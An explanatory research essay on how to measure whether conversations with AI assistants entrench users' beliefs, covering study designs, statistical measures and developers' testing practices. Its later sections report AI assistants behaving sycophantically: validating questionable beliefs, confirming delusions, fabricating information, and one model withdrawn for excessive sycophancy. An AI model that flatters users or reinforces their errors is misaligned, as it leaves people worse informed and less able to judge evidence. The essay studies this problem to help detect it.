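Researchers can use factual questions with known answers to tell learning from entrenchment. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured both knowledge and confidence before and after people in the United States and India talked to a chatbot about issues such as crime rates, air quality and unemployment. With both measures, researchers can see whether confidence grew without knowledge. Separating people whose first answer was right from those whose first answer was wrong is even more useful. If a conversation provides a fair sample of good evidence, it should, on average, make people who were right surer of their first answer and people who were wrong less sure. If the people who were wrong also become surer of their first answer, the conversation has entrenched them.

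The facts that participants are asked about should bear on the contested question. In a study of rent control, researchers could ask whether San Francisco's policy reduced the supply of rental housing. Diamond, McQuade and Qian found that it did, so a supporter who grows more confident that it didn't is worse informed. This measure can't show whether anyone's support for the policy is too strong, since that also depends on their values, but it can show whether their reasons are getting better or worse.

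In a second test, participants either chat with the assistant or write alone, and then everyone receives new evidence against their view. The evidence must be something the assistant did not discuss, or the chat group will already have adjusted to it. If people who chatted change their views less than people who wrote alone, the chat may have made them more resistant to opposing evidence.

The comparison has to allow for where people started. Suppose a new study should divide anyone's odds by three. Someone who is 70 per cent sure should then drop to 44 per cent, a fall of 26 points, while someone who is 90 per cent sure should drop to 75 per cent, a fall of 15 points, even though both give the study the same weight. If a chat legitimately raised people from 70 to 90 per cent, the smaller fall would make them look stubborn when they were not. For beliefs about facts, researchers should therefore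 compare the factor by which the odds fell.

A delayed follow-up shows whether the change lasts. Rahman and colleagues found a shift that had almost disappeared by the next dilemma in the same session, which people considered without an AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36 to 42 per cent of the persuasive effect remained a month later. The effect of reinforcement might fade at either rate, or more slowly, since people may keep rehearsing a view they already like.

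### Ceilings, guesses and dropouts

Ceiling effects can distort both shifts. In the example with a common shift of 1 and an own-side shift of 3, if a quarter of the supporters had started at 100 and could not move up, their group's change would have been 3 points instead of 4. The common shift would then have been 0.5 and the own-side shift 2.5. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking each person about an issue on which that person has a side but still has room to move. The results will then provide little information about the most extreme users, for whom a test of resistance is more informative.

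Participants may also guess what the researchers want to find. People who discuss rent control and are then asked about it can do this easily, and may report a change to be helpful or stick to their first answer to seem consistent. People who talked about travel have fewer clues, so guessing can create a difference between the groups. Rahman and colleagues told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and revealed its purpose only at the end. Walter made the follow-up a month later look like somebody else's survey by using a different researcher name, changing the page design and adding unrelated questions.

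Walter also cites an estimate that such guessing typically moves answers by about 0.13 standard deviations, and argues that it cannot explain an effect of 0.42. That is reasonable for persuasion, but an entrenchment effect may well be only 0.1 or 0.2, which guessing alone could produce. Disguising a study's purpose is therefore more important when the study measures entrenchment.

Announcing the task can also affect answers. In a second experiment by Walter, people who knew they were about to talk to another person gave different answers about their political opponents before the conversation began. Researchers should therefore collect the starting answers before telling participants which group they are in.

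Unequal dropout can undo the randomization. Suppose 400 people talk to a blunt assistant, and 40 of them would have strengthened their beliefs by 10 points while the rest would not have changed, for a true average rise of 1 point. If those 40 get annoyed and leave, the study will find no change. Researchers should offer to pay people who leave early for answering the final questions, and report how many left each group.

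In Walter's follow-up, 70 per cent of participants returned after an average of 29 days. The original effect was almost the same among them as among all participants, which is reassuring, but this does not show that those who didn't return kept their new opinions equally well.

Excluding careless participants can cause the same problem as dropout. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen removed 23 people for failing attention checks, and two of the checks came after the task. If one tool had tired people more than the other, those two checks would have removed different kinds of people from the two groups. Checks made before random assignment don't carry this risk.

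### How many people does a study need?

For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², or about 15.7 ÷ d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 allows a 5 per cent risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that is. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 390 people per group. An effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570, because halving the effect quadruples the number.

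Most existing studies are too small to separate entrenchment from persuasion. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen planned for a moderate effect of 0.5 standard deviations. With about 97 people using each tool, they could reliably have detected a difference of 0.4, but would probably have missed one of 0.2. Rahman and colleagues note that detecting a change in the spread of opinions takes even larger samples than detecting a change in the average. This is a good reason to make the own-side shift the main outcome, because it uses everyone's answers and requires no more people than an ordinary comparison of averages. Testing whether the shift is larger on one kind of topic than another takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall shift of the same size.

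Adjusting for people's starting answers can reduce the number of participants a study needs. In Walter's second experiment, people's starting distance from the middle and a few other variables explained 48 per cent of the variation in their final distance, so adjusting for these would cut the required number roughly in half. Conlon and Schwardmann gained efficiency by comparing the same people with and without an assistant. This design suits small, unfamiliar decisions, but in a study of political beliefs, people who had already discussed one issue with an assistant might approach the next one differently or guess the study's purpose.

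A follow-up needs the most people. If an effect of 0.2 standard deviations shrinks to 40 per cent of its size in a month, researchers will need to detect an effect of 0.08. If their analysis doesn't use participants' starting answers, they would need about 2,450 people in each group to come back.

### A complete design

A study combining these elements could start by surveying people on about ten contested issues, several days before the experiment. People would rate their position and certainty on each issue, and answer factual questions with known answers. The researchers would then choose one issue for each person on which they took a side but were not near the end of either scale, with equal numbers of people on each side. They would also include some undecided people to check the common shift.

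On the day of the experiment, they would randomly assign people to five groups of 1,600, each with a ten-minute task:

- talking to a default assistant, starting with a message that states their view
- talking to the same assistant, starting with a message that does not
- writing about the issue alone
- reading the assistant's half of another person's conversation about the issue, taken equally often from someone on each side
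- talking to the assistant about travel

Not counting the undecided participants, that makes 8,000 people, about twice as many as Hewitt and colleagues recruited. The researchers would keep the assistant's model and instructions fixed and publish the full instructions. Immediately afterwards, everyone would rate their position and their certainty in their original view, and answer the factual questions again, with unrelated questions mixed in. At the very end, they would say what they thought the study was about.

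A month later, participants would answer the main questions again in a survey that looked unrelated. They would then read a new article against their side and rate their views again, since reading it earlier would distort the follow-up answers. If 70 per cent of participants returned and adjusting for their starting answers removed half of the variation, comparing the travel group with the two groups that had discussed the issue could detect an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations.

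Before collecting data, the researchers would commit to two main outcomes, the own-side shift and the change in certainty, and to one main test, the comparison with the travel group. The other groups would help explain the result.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both sides move the same way after discussing the issue | Persuasion |
| The sides move apart equally after chatting and after writing alone | Thinking about the issue |
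| People whose factual answers were right become surer, and those who were wrong less sure | Learning |
| The sides move apart more after chatting than after writing, and people who were wrong become surer | Entrenchment by the conversation |
| Positions stay the same, but people who chatted give the new article less weight than people who wrote alone | Entrenchment that a survey of opinions would miss |

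If the assistant did entrench people, a second experiment could test why by randomly varying individual replies, for example by adding an objection to some but not others.

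## Which measures show entrenchment, and how does each mislead?

No single measure shows entrenchment. Most of those in use can rise without it or stay flat when it occurs. Two measures from the same experiment can also seem to conflict. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a chat with the ordinary assistant brought people's choices closer together but made people surer of those choices. It also brought their guesses about what others would choose closer together, by 0.11 standard deviations.

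Each formula below describes one group of people, and the result means little without a comparison group.

### Certainty ratings

The simplest measure is a direct question about how sure people are:

change in certainty = certainty in the original view after − certainty in the original view before

This would detect a conversation that left Nadia's position at 70 but raised her certainty from 60 to 90. The question has to specify her "original view" because she may change sides. Suppose she turns against car-free centres, and the second survey asks only how sure she is of "your view". If she answers 80, she will seem 20 points more certain of a belief she has abandoned. Researchers can avoid this by showing her the earlier answer and asking how sure she is that it was right.

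Putting her view into words may also make Nadia surer of what it is, without making her surer that it is correct. Researchers should therefore ask how sure she is that it is correct. Even then, her rating alone can't show whether she learned something or was only reassured.

Some studies combine certainty and position in one scale. In *Just the Facts*, a model turned each person's conspiracy belief into a standard statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). This scale works for claims that are either true or false but works badly for policies, because someone who answers 50 about closing a city centre to cars might be undecided or might be certain that a partial ban is best.

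### Extremity

extremity = |position − midpoint|

The vertical bars mean that only the distance counts, not the direction. If Nadia drops from 70 to 20, her extremity rises from 20 to 30, even though she has changed sides.

Random changes can raise extremity too. Suppose a hundred people start at 52, then half move up 10 points and half move down 10. Their average position is still 52, but their average extremity, measured as distance from the midpoint of 50, has risen from 2 to 10.

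Both problems disappear if researchers keep track of the side each person started on:

own-side movement = side × (position after − position before)

Here, side is +1 for people who started above the midpoint and −1 for people who started below it. Nadia scores 1 × (20 − 70) = −50, and the hundred people near the midpoint average zero. The own-side shift is the mean of the two sides' average scores, minus the same figure for the comparison group.

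Own-side movement still can't capture entrenchment in people who are already at the end of the scale. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, faced a similar problem when they tested an AI that makes distant policy risks feel personal. Answers to two attitude questions had barely changed in their first experiment, so the second used seven sliders from 0 to 100, partly to reduce ceiling effects. A finer scale leaves room for people who would otherwise pick the top box for lack of a milder option, but not for people who drag the slider to the end.

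### Spread of opinion

Researchers often measure polarization by how widely opinions are spread, using the standard deviation or its square, the variance. The variance can grow for two different reasons:

variance after = variance before + variance of the changes + 2 × covariance of the changes with the starting positions

The covariance is positive if people who started higher moved up more than people who started lower, and negative if they moved up less. It is the only term that depends on where people started. The variance of the changes adds to the spread of opinions even if everyone moves at random.

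Suppose people's opinions start with a standard deviation of 3 points, then change by amounts that have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to where each person started. The new variance is 9 + 1 = 10, so the standard deviation rises to 3.16, even though people had no tendency to move further towards their own side.

This may be what happened in DeliberationBench. Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation rose by 0.11 on the political questions. If it started at 3, the variance rose by about 0.67, from 9 to 9.67. Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points. If upward and downward changes roughly cancelled out, their variance was at least 0.94², or about 0.88, which is more than the total increase. The covariance term must then have been negative, so people on average moved slightly back towards the middle while the spread grew. Errors in the ratings could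 account for some of that movement.

The spread can also miss entrenchment. It stays the same if everyone becomes surer of an unchanged position, and it falls if people settle on the same false belief.

Researchers can learn more by comparing each part of the distribution between groups. Ashkinaze and colleagues did this for how close a risk felt to people's own lives, and found that the effect came mostly from the lower end, where fewer people felt that the issue had little to do with them. If a conversation polarized people, the lowest tenth of opinions should be lower than in the comparison group and the highest tenth higher. This comparison still describes the group rather than its members, since the people at the top after a chat may not be those who started there.

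### The gap between sides

gap = average position of people who started on one side − average position of people who started on the other

A conversation changes this gap by twice the own-side shift, so the narrowing of 0.22 that Conlon and Schwardmann found is an own-side shift of −0.11.

The gap between the two sides' average opinions and the overall spread of opinion can move in opposite directions when most people lean the same way. Suppose 90 of 100 people support a policy. The gap between supporters and opponents grows from 40 points to 50, while the standard deviation within each side falls from 15 to 10. The overall variance is the variance within the sides plus 0.9 × 0.1 × gap², so it falls from 225 + 144 = 369 to 100 + 225 = 325 even though the gap has widened.

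Careless answers can make the gap look smaller, especially when people have only two options. Suppose 90 per cent of those who lean towards an option choose it, as do 10 per cent of those who lean away from it. If a tiring chat makes a tenth of people answer at random, these figures become 86 and 14 per cent, and the gap falls from 80 points to 72. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for this. In most of their tasks, typical choices were far from the ends of the scale. When they excluded two-option tasks, the gap did not narrow significantly more in the tasks where typical choices were closest to the ends.

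Some studies group people by party instead of by starting position. If a Democrat who opposes a wealth tax comes to oppose it more strongly, her existing view has been reinforced, but the gap between the parties shrinks. This is one reason Hewitt and colleagues' finding of no detectable change in the party gap can't rule out reinforcement.

"Polarization" can also refer to feelings rather than opinions. Kim and colleagues measured it by asking how warmly people felt towards each party and how much they thought each party's supporters would agree with them. People can feel warmer towards their opponents without becoming any less entrenched in their own beliefs.

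### Belief switch and belief shift

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) introduces two measures that compare a person's rating before and after reading an AI response. In the experiment, 304 Americans each judged 24 claims, half of them factual and half matters of opinion. They rated each claim on a slider from 0 to 100 that could not rest on 50, read a response and then rated the claim again. The researchers subtracted 50 from every rating, so that its sign shows the person's side, and calculated:

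belief switch = 1 if before × after is negative, and 0 otherwise

belief shift = a × (after − before)

Here a is +1 if the response supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it.

A switch is a change of sides, so moving from 51 to 49 on the slider counts as one, but falling from 99 to 51 does not. Counting switches can therefore miss real effects. Responses in a highly confident tone moved people 13.2 points towards the AI's side, compared with 10.6 for hesitant ones, but did not make them significantly more likely to switch.

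Belief shift captures such changes but doesn't distinguish persuasion from reinforcement. If a response supports a claim, someone whose belief in it rises from 70 to 80 and someone whose belief rises from 30 to 40 both score +10. The researchers therefore also sorted the results into five categories.

| Category | What the person did | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Changed sides to agree with the response | 21.0% |
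| Reinforcement | Strengthened a view that the response supported | 28.7% |
| Weakening | Kept a view that the response opposed, but held it less strongly | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | Gave the same rating | 22.1% |
| Deviation | Moved away from the side the response took | 19.3% |

The 28.7 per cent is not a rate of entrenchment. The responses to factual claims were always correct, so people who became surer after reading one had often learned something.

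Belief shift has a more basic problem in conversations that argue for nothing, because its formula needs the AI's stance. If an assistant gives Marcus three points for rent control and three against, a has no value. Even when a response did take a side, people misread that side 9.8 per cent of the time. They moved away from the AI's actual side in 75 per cent of those cases, compared with 13 per cent of the others. When the researchers used the side people thought the response had taken, such deviations fell from 19.3 to 12.2 per cent of all cases. Replacing a with the person's own starting side avoids the problem by turning belief shift into own-side movement.

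### Resistance to counter-evidence

For a factual belief, researchers can measure how much weight people give to a piece of evidence against it:

weight = odds before the evidence ÷ odds after it

If someone's confidence drops from 80 to 50 per cent, their odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1, a factor of 4, so the weight is 4. A lower weight means more resistance.

In *Just the Facts*, an AI argued against people's beliefs. Researchers could adapt this procedure by first having one group chat with an AI about the belief and another group write about it. Both groups should then read the same fixed counterarguments, because a live AI would adjust its arguments to whatever people had learned to say in the first conversation, and the groups would not face the same challenge.

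The formula doesn't work for people who are completely certain, because a probability of 100 per cent means infinite odds. Researchers could treat 100 as 99 or 99.9. If the person then drops to 90 per cent, the weight is 11 using 99 and 111 using 99.9. Researchers should choose the substitute value in advance and check whether other values change the result.

People can also become harder to persuade for good reasons. Suppose an assistant explains to Marcus why comparing one city before and after a new law is a weak way to judge the law's effect. The next day he reads an article that relies on such a comparison, and he barely changes his mind. To distinguish this from entrenchment, researchers could randomly assign people to read a strong study or a weak one. People who have learned to judge evidence will resist mainly the weak study, while entrenched people will resist both.

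### Calibration against known answers

When questions have known answers, researchers can compare how sure people are with how often they are right:

overconfidence = average stated probability of being right − share of answers that are right

This average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a hundred people are each 70 per cent sure of an answer, and 70 of them are right. A chat then makes half of them 90 per cent sure and the other half 50 per cent sure, regardless of who is right, and nobody changes their answer. Average overconfidence is zero before and after the chat, although everyone's confidence is now off by 20 points.

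The Brier score catches this:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. In this example the score rises from 0.21 to 0.25, the score people would get by saying "50 per cent" every time.

Neither measure applies directly to values. Marcus could be well calibrated about rents and evictions but still far too sure that rent control is fair.

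### The Martingale Score

The Martingale Score is attractive for contested questions because it doesn't require a right answer. It treats beliefs as probabilities and tests whether the prior belief predicts the change. He and colleagues fit the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

and take the slope as the score:

M = β₁ = covariance of the changes with the prior beliefs ÷ variance of the prior beliefs

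If M is 0.1, someone who starts at 80 per cent will typically move up 2 points more than someone who starts at 60. The score uses the same covariance as the formula for spread, so it isolates the part of a growing spread that depends on where people began.

The justification comes from Bayes' rule. In the asthma example, Nadia's belief starts at 70 per cent. Before she hears about the trial, she has a 62 per cent chance of a positive result, which would raise her belief to about 90 per cent, and a 38 per cent chance of a negative one, which would lower it to about 37 per cent. Her expected belief afterwards is 0.62 × 90 + 0.38 × 37, or about 70 per cent, which is where she started.

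If the expected change is zero at every starting belief, you can't predict the changes from prior beliefs, so the covariance and M are both zero, apart from chance. Probability theorists call a quantity with no expected change a martingale.

He et al. used the score to study language models reasoning step by step. They gave six models three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, debates from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each step.

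The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the debates, so entrenchment was strongest on the questions that depended most on opinion. These figures are per step, and the effect can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically made little difference (0.072, compared with 0.075 without instructions).

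In forecasting, where the answers eventually became known, higher scores went with worse predictions. The forecasts were slightly better than answering 50 per cent every time when the score was near zero, and worse when it was about 0.04. This is good evidence that the score measures something harmful. However, a model may hedge a conclusion at first and then state it plainly. The judge would score this as growing belief, although only the wording had become firmer.

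A model's score for its own reasoning is probably a poor guide to how it treats users. He and colleagues briefly tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for being too sycophantic. It scored 0.070 on the debates and a later version scored 0.067, although the instructions in the two tests were not identical.

### Can the score be used on people?

People don't rate their beliefs perfectly, and this pushes the score down. A rating's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people. If the reliability is 0.8, the other 0.2 of the variance is error. Someone whose rating is 40 points above average has probably rated a little too high that day, and is likely to be about 32 points above average next time. The rating falls by 8 points even though the belief hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

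If the errors in the two ratings are unrelated and equally large, the measured score is:

measured M = reliability × true M − (1 − reliability)

With a reliability of 0.8 and no real effect, the score is −0.2. Real entrenchment of 0.1 raises it by 0.08, to −0.12. Because the raw score is still negative, it would be read as people becoming less entrenched when they had become more entrenched.

A comparison group solves most of this problem. Its score would be −0.2, which is 0.08 below −0.12, and dividing that difference by the reliability recovers the true 0.1. Similarly, the useful figure in Leung and Urminsky's caffeine study is the 0.09 difference between the two search groups' slopes, not either slope alone.

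The slope can also be negative when everyone moves further towards their own side. Suppose all the participants favour rent control. Those who start at 60 per cent rise to 70, and those who start at 90 rise to 92. The higher starters moved less, so the slope is (2 − 10) ÷ (90 − 60), or about −0.27. The average own-side movement is still positive, because it measures only movement away from the midpoint.

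For policy opinions, Bayes' rule does not imply that the slope should be zero, because a rating of 70 for support of a wealth tax is not a 70 per cent probability of anything. Researchers can still compare the slopes of two groups, but the comparison only describes whose opinions moved.

Even for probabilities, a score other than zero does not prove bad reasoning. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) shows that the martingale property follows from Bayesian rationality only if people have correct beliefs about how likely each piece of evidence is. He and colleagues cite it for the stronger claim that the property defines Bayesian rationality. Without correct beliefs, any pattern of changes is consistent with Bayes' rule under some set of beliefs about the evidence, as long as there are finitely many possibilities and people have not ruled any out. A user who reasons perfectly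 could therefore produce a positive score by wrongly assuming that an assistant picks its points at random. That is still entrenchment as defined here, because the belief has grown more than the evidence warrants.

### Comparing movement with certainty gained

If researchers ask for several ratings during a conversation, they can use a related test. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define two quantities for a belief with probability p:

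movement = sum of (each change in p)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For a rational person with correct beliefs about the evidence, total movement in beliefs should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. Movement is larger than that if someone keeps changing their mind without becoming surer, and smaller if they become very sure with few changes of direction. Strong confirmation bias produces too little movement.

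Suppose Marcus's confidence rises from 60 to 92 per cent in eight steps of 4 points. His movement is 8 × 0.04², or about 0.013, while his uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.074, a drop of 0.166. That drop is about thirteen times as large as his movement would normally justify. A fair sample of evidence would usually have included some that lowered his confidence.

Augenblick and Rabin show that a single series of very small changes, like the one in this conversation, is not enough to reject rational updating. They recommend using the standard version of their test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take more than 230 people like Marcus. Large rating errors also add false movement, which hides entrenchment. If each of his ratings were typically off by 5 points, his measured movement would be about four times as high. Asking for nine ratings in one chat could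 also make him think harder than he normally would.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over three thousand real people who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasters' beliefs moved 20 per cent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. They erred in the opposite direction from Marcus.

### When everyone becomes certain and the score is zero

Both tests can miss entrenchment completely. The Martingale Score is zero with Batista and Griffiths's sycophantic assistant if people voice each view in proportion to how much they believe it.

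Suppose users consider each of many claims 60 per cent likely, and 60 per cent of the claims are true. After long conversations with this assistant, users become practically certain that a claim is true for 60 per cent of the claims, and practically certain that it is false for the other 40 per cent. Augenblick and Rabin's test also detects no problem. If each user's belief changes in one jump, average movement is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, which equals the fall in uncertainty.

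Testing users on questions with known answers reveals the problem. Users were 60 per cent sure of their answers and right 60 per cent of the time. Now they are nearly 100 per cent sure, but their new certainty is no better guide to the truth than their original hunch. The 60 per cent who became sure of their original answer are right 60 per cent of the time, and the 40 per cent who switched are right 40 per cent of the time, so users are right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of cases. Their overconfidence has risen from zero to about 48 points.

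Certainty ratings would also show a large rise, but only if researchers asked how certain each user was of the view they voiced at the start of the chat. Otherwise, a user who leaned towards "true" but voiced "false", and then became certain of "false", would seem to have lost certainty.

### Pairing certainty with knowledge

*Learning Through Dialogue* shows why studies should measure knowledge as well as certainty. It analyzed 397 conversations between 152 people and a tutoring chatbot. Users' confidence in their understanding rose more when the chatbot devoted more of its text to explanation. Users' own reflection, as measured by the words they used, accounted for only part of this link. By contrast, how actively users engaged accounted for all of the link between explanation and knowledge. This suggests that a good explanation can make people feel they understand an issue better even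 if they have not done the thinking needed to learn about it.

These are correlations, and people who reflect more may differ in other ways. The chatbot's instructions also contained the knowledge test questions, although it was told not to give away the answers. An ordinary assistant wouldn't have the questions, so its users would probably gain less on a similar test.

Knowledge and certainty are easier to compare if both are in the same units. Researchers could give people ten factual questions about rent control and then ask how many they think they got right:

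excess confidence = change in estimated score − change in actual score

If Marcus's estimate rises from 5 to 8 while his score rises from 5 to 6, his excess is 2 questions. The questions should include facts that count against each side. Otherwise a one-sided conversation could raise his score by teaching him only the facts that favour rent control.

### Asking users whether a chat reinforced their view

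A much simpler method would be to ask people directly whether a conversation had reinforced what they already thought. Their answers would show how they experienced the chat, but they are a poor measure of change. In DeliberationBench, people were about equally likely to say that the chat had changed their views on political questions and on chatbot questions, although their ratings changed more on the chatbot questions. Their answers also did not indicate the direction of the change.

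Participants in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* rated how much each response had influenced them. They rated highly confident and moderately confident responses almost the same (61.9 and 63.1 out of 100), although the moderately confident ones changed their beliefs more. Miller and colleagues found stronger evidence that self-reports can mislead, since people reported polarization that did not show up in their attitude ratings.

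"It reinforced my view" can also mean that the assistant gave a good new argument or was pleasant to talk to. A company could use such reports to choose conversations for closer study, but not to estimate how many users have become entrenched.

### Which measures to report

| Measure | What it can detect | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty in the original view | Growing surer without changing position | The rise was justified, or the survey asked about a new view |
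| Extremity | Positions further from the midpoint | People change sides or move at random near the midpoint |
| Own-side movement | Movement towards the side people started on | People have no room left on the scale |
| Spread of opinion | Wider disagreement overall | People change by different amounts in no particular direction |
| Gap between sides | Opposing groups moving apart | Careless answers narrow it, or party stands in for starting side |
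| Belief switch | Changes of side | People strengthen a view they already held |
| Belief shift | Movement towards the AI's stance | The assistant takes no stance, or users misread it |
| Resistance | A belief that has become harder to correct | People have learned to spot weak evidence |
| Overconfidence and Brier score | Certainty that outruns accuracy | The question has no known answer |
| Martingale Score | Changes that prior belief predicts | Ratings contain error, or evidence follows the view each user voices |
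| Movement against uncertainty | Certainty gained with too few changes of mind | Rating errors are large, or evidence follows the view each user voices |
| Users' own reports | How people experienced the chat | Researchers treat them as a measure of change |

Studies should report at least four measures, each compared with a group that did not have the conversation: the common shift, the own-side shift, the change in certainty about the original view, and the change in overconfidence on factual questions related to the issue. Together, these help researchers distinguish between persuasion, entrenchment and learning. They require one position rating, one certainty rating and about ten factual questions, all asked before and after the chat. Researchers who can hold a second session with the same people should add a test of resistance.

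## Should AI developers track entrenchment, and how could they?

Developers should probably track entrenchment, because evidence about it is limited and they are well placed to gather more. The most informative method would be a randomized panel, in which researchers measure paid volunteers' beliefs before and after they talk to an unreleased model. Developers already test for related problems, such as political bias and sycophancy, but they mostly examine what the model writes, which is a poor predictor of what users end up believing.

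### What developers test now

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of even-handedness, which the company ran on six models. A model is even-handed if it engages with opposing political views equally deeply and analyses them equally well.

A model could be even-handed in this sense and still entrench people. Suppose it gives Marcus four points for rent control and one against, and gives an opponent of rent control four points against and one for. Neither side gets a better answer than the other, but both users mostly get arguments for what they already believe.

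Graders can also disagree about what counts as even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded answers to 250 of the prompts. GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair of answers even when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Stray and colleagues object that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic disclose too little about how they test neutrality, consider only American liberal and conservative slant, and do not ask people to judge the answers.

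Developers also test for sycophancy, which Anthropic lists among the behaviours it investigated in Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic tests separately for manipulation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, covers the model's ability to run influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

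No heading in the card's five-page table of contents refers to users' beliefs before and after a conversation. The closest is "Misleading users", in a section on the model's own behaviour. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the newer card, again includes a section on malicious influence campaigns. Tests for such campaigns show whether somebody could use the model to manipulate others, but they tell us little about entrenchment, which can happen when nobody is trying to manipulate anyone.

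### A study of 1.5 million real conversations

Anthropic researchers came closer to measuring entrenchment in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation might disempower the user, which they define as making the user's beliefs less accurate, or their value judgements or actions less true to their own values.

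To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations for them. One model filtered out irrelevant chats, such as requests for help with code. A stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The system then grouped similar cases and summarized them.

The category closest to entrenchment is "reality distortion potential". A conversation counts as mild if the assistant is sycophantic or leaves a small error uncorrected, moderate if it validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information, and severe if it confirms delusions or makes things up. Anthropic estimates that 1 in 60 conversations is mild, 1 in 245 is moderate and about 1 in 1,300 is severe. Ordinary entrenchment, like Marcus's, would more likely count as mild or moderate than severe.

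Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism in the moderate and severe cases, and outright fabrication was rare. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built further claims on it.

These figures measure what happened in the chat, not how anyone's beliefs changed. Someone who was already certain that a neighbour was spying on them could produce the same transcript as someone who began with a vague suspicion. The researchers also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief, such as "you've opened my eyes", and found them in 0.048 per cent of conversations. They consider this a likely lower bound, because a chat can distort someone's beliefs without leaving such a sign.

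The ratings are also coarse. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

This kind of tracking can detect a trend without explaining it. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was a change in the models, in how people used them, or in who gave ratings.

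### What European law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

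The Act covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, so the developer does not have to intend the harm. But most unintended entrenchment probably falls outside the ban. Marcus could become too sure about rent control without making any decision, let alone a seriously harmful one. The ban might apply if an assistant kept confirming someone's delusion until they gave up their medication, but a court would still have to decide whether agreeing with the user is a manipulative or deceptive technique.

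The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer. Signatories with the most capable models must assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's description of this risk covers beliefs as well as behaviour, and mentions influence over many turns of conversation. But it concerns the "strategic distortion" of beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, which suggests that someone or something is pursuing an aim, so an assistant that merely agrees too readily does not fit it well. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a company could choose to include entrenchment, but the code does not clearly require it to measure users' beliefs.

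### Four ways to track entrenchment

| Method | Cost | What it can show | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring real transcripts | Cents per conversation | How one-sided the assistant's answers are in everyday use | Software has to read private conversations |
| Simulated users | Cents per conversation | How answers change with the view a user states | No real users involved |
| Randomized panels | Tens of thousands of dollars | Whether a conversation changes people's beliefs | Paid volunteers give consent |
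| Opt-in surveys of users | Little per answer, but the product has to be adapted | How beliefs change in everyday use, among volunteers | The company collects people's opinions |

**Scoring transcripts.** Tarimanishvili (2026), in *Large Language Models and Polarization*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, shows how cheap scoring can be and how badly an index can mislead. Tarimanishvili generated 1,400 conversations between simulated Americans and two older models, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded every reply from 0 to 1 on three qualities, which make up the Polarization Reinforcement Index:

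index = agreement + emotional validation − challenge

The index can range from −1 to 2, and the average was 0.80. The whole project cost about $323 in model usage fees. Grading cost $84 of that, or 6 cents a conversation, so a company could score 100,000 similar conversations for about $6,000.

The index gives sympathy as much weight as agreement. A reply that agrees without sympathy scores 1, and so does a very sympathetic one that neither agrees nor objects. But experiments by Rathje and colleagues suggest that one-sided facts make people more certain, while validation mostly makes the conversation more enjoyable.

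There is also reason to doubt that the index measures political reinforcement. Conversations that opened with a non-political question, such as how to learn to cook or which dog to choose, scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.81 for political ones. Simulated users with hard-left or hard-right views received higher scores than those who leaned only slightly left or right, but this gap was larger in the non-political conversations (about 0.19) than in the ordinary political ones (0.13). Reinforcement of strong political opinions could explain a gap, but not why it was larger when the opening question wasn't political. The simulated extremists may have brought up politics in these conversations, or the grades may have reflected their emphatic style. Having people check some of the grades might have revealed the reason, but Tarimanishvili did not do this.

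Developers could build a better index by counting the considerations on each side, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, and having people check a sample of the counts. The index still would not show which considerations the user already knew.

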